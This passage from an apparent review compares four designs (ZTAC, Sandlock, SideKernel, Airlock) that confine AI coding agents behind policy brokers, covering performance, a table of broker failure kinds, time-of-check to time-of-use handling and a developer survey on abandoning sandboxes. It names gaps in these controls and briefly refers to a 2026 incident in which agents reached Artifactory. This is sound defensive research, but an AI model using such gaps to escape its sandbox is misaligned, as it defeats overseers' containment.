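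Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attempts to stop the system from working, and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. The last exclusion matters for an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026. If the policy had allowed the agents to contact Artifactory, Airlock would have logged their connections but not corrected Artifactory's flaws.

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock, so they used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the features in software. The speed figures are therefore estimates. They reported no attempts to attack it. On 12 agent tasks, with six runs each, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 with the ledger on. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, but most of each task's time was spent waiting for the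 language model. Large transfers between the two virtual machines ran at half the normal speed or less.

### Which broker failures the designs address

The table compares the designs against the four broad kinds of broker failure. Its entries are judgments based on how each system works, and only ZTAC's are also supported by substantial attack tests.

| Design | Memory errors in the broker | Wrong policy decisions | Excess authority | Unintended brokers |
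|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTAC | Reduced by a small broker in Rust | Main aim; checks the object at use | Limits programs, hosts and approvals | Blocks local daemons; restricts known files that other programs run |
| Sandlock | Reduced by Rust and by leaving fixed rules to the kernel | Prevents changes between check and use | Runs without administrator rights; can separate stages | Can hold file changes for review before they reach the project |
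| SideKernel | Not a focus | Asks the user about outside files | Shares one folder; keeps Claude's credentials outside | Separates the agent from the host, but host programs still read the project |
| Airlock | Preserves earlier logs if the broker falls | Checks files and connections outside the agent's machine | Uses credentials only for approved destinations | Removes the agent's direct access to host services |

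Memory errors remain a danger in all four designs, because each relies on a large kernel, hypervisor or body of firmware that its developers did not write. A reviewer would have to read ZTAC's 3,164 lines of new code, but ZTAC also depends on that existing code working correctly.

The designs also narrow the agent's requests in different ways. ZTAC requires the agent to request almost everything, so its broker can apply one policy throughout but must interpret many requests. Sandlock's supervisor receives fewer kinds of request because the kernel handles the rest. SideKernel lets the agent work freely on the shared project and involves the user only when the agent requests anything beyond it. Airlock reduces the channels to two, but they carry all of the agent's file and network requests.

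### Whether developers would keep using them

A narrower broker may break ordinary development work, and developers may respond by switching it off. ZTAC's results support the first concern. The configurations with weaker protection completed all seven workflows, but ZTAC failed at three tasks that are routine for a coding agent: creating a Python environment, building software with a program that starts another, and making a Git commit with a common shortcut. The simulated reviewer also had to answer eight prompts in 46 operations, or about one for every six operations.

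The evidence that developers then give up comes mainly from a survey by Prasakis. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight mentioned having to set everything up again, eight mentioned trouble with networking, and seven said sharing files was hard or slow.

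However, few respondents had given up. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had not considered it and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Another 7 thought that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so the survey may count some people who run a sandbox as never having used one. The survey was informal. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security. The results suggest that a sandbox that is on by default would protect more people than a stricter one that developers have to find and configure.

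Sandlock is the best evidence that a careful broker does not have to break development tools. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, the build tool make and the test tool pytest unmodified in Sandlock, after granting access to the temporary directories the tools needed. That is a short list, and they leave a systematic study for later. Airlock can also run unmodified agents, though the tests did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

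Part of the difference comes from how ZTAC and Sandlock handle time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. ZTAC forbids programs from starting other programs, so that nothing the agent has launched can still be running when the broker checks the next file. Sandlock allows programs to start others and pauses them when a check requires it. Commey calls ZTAC's ban blunt and suggests that it could be lifted if the operating system guaranteed that every program started by a request ended when the request did. Linux has a feature that could provide this guarantee, but ZTAC runs only on macOS so far.
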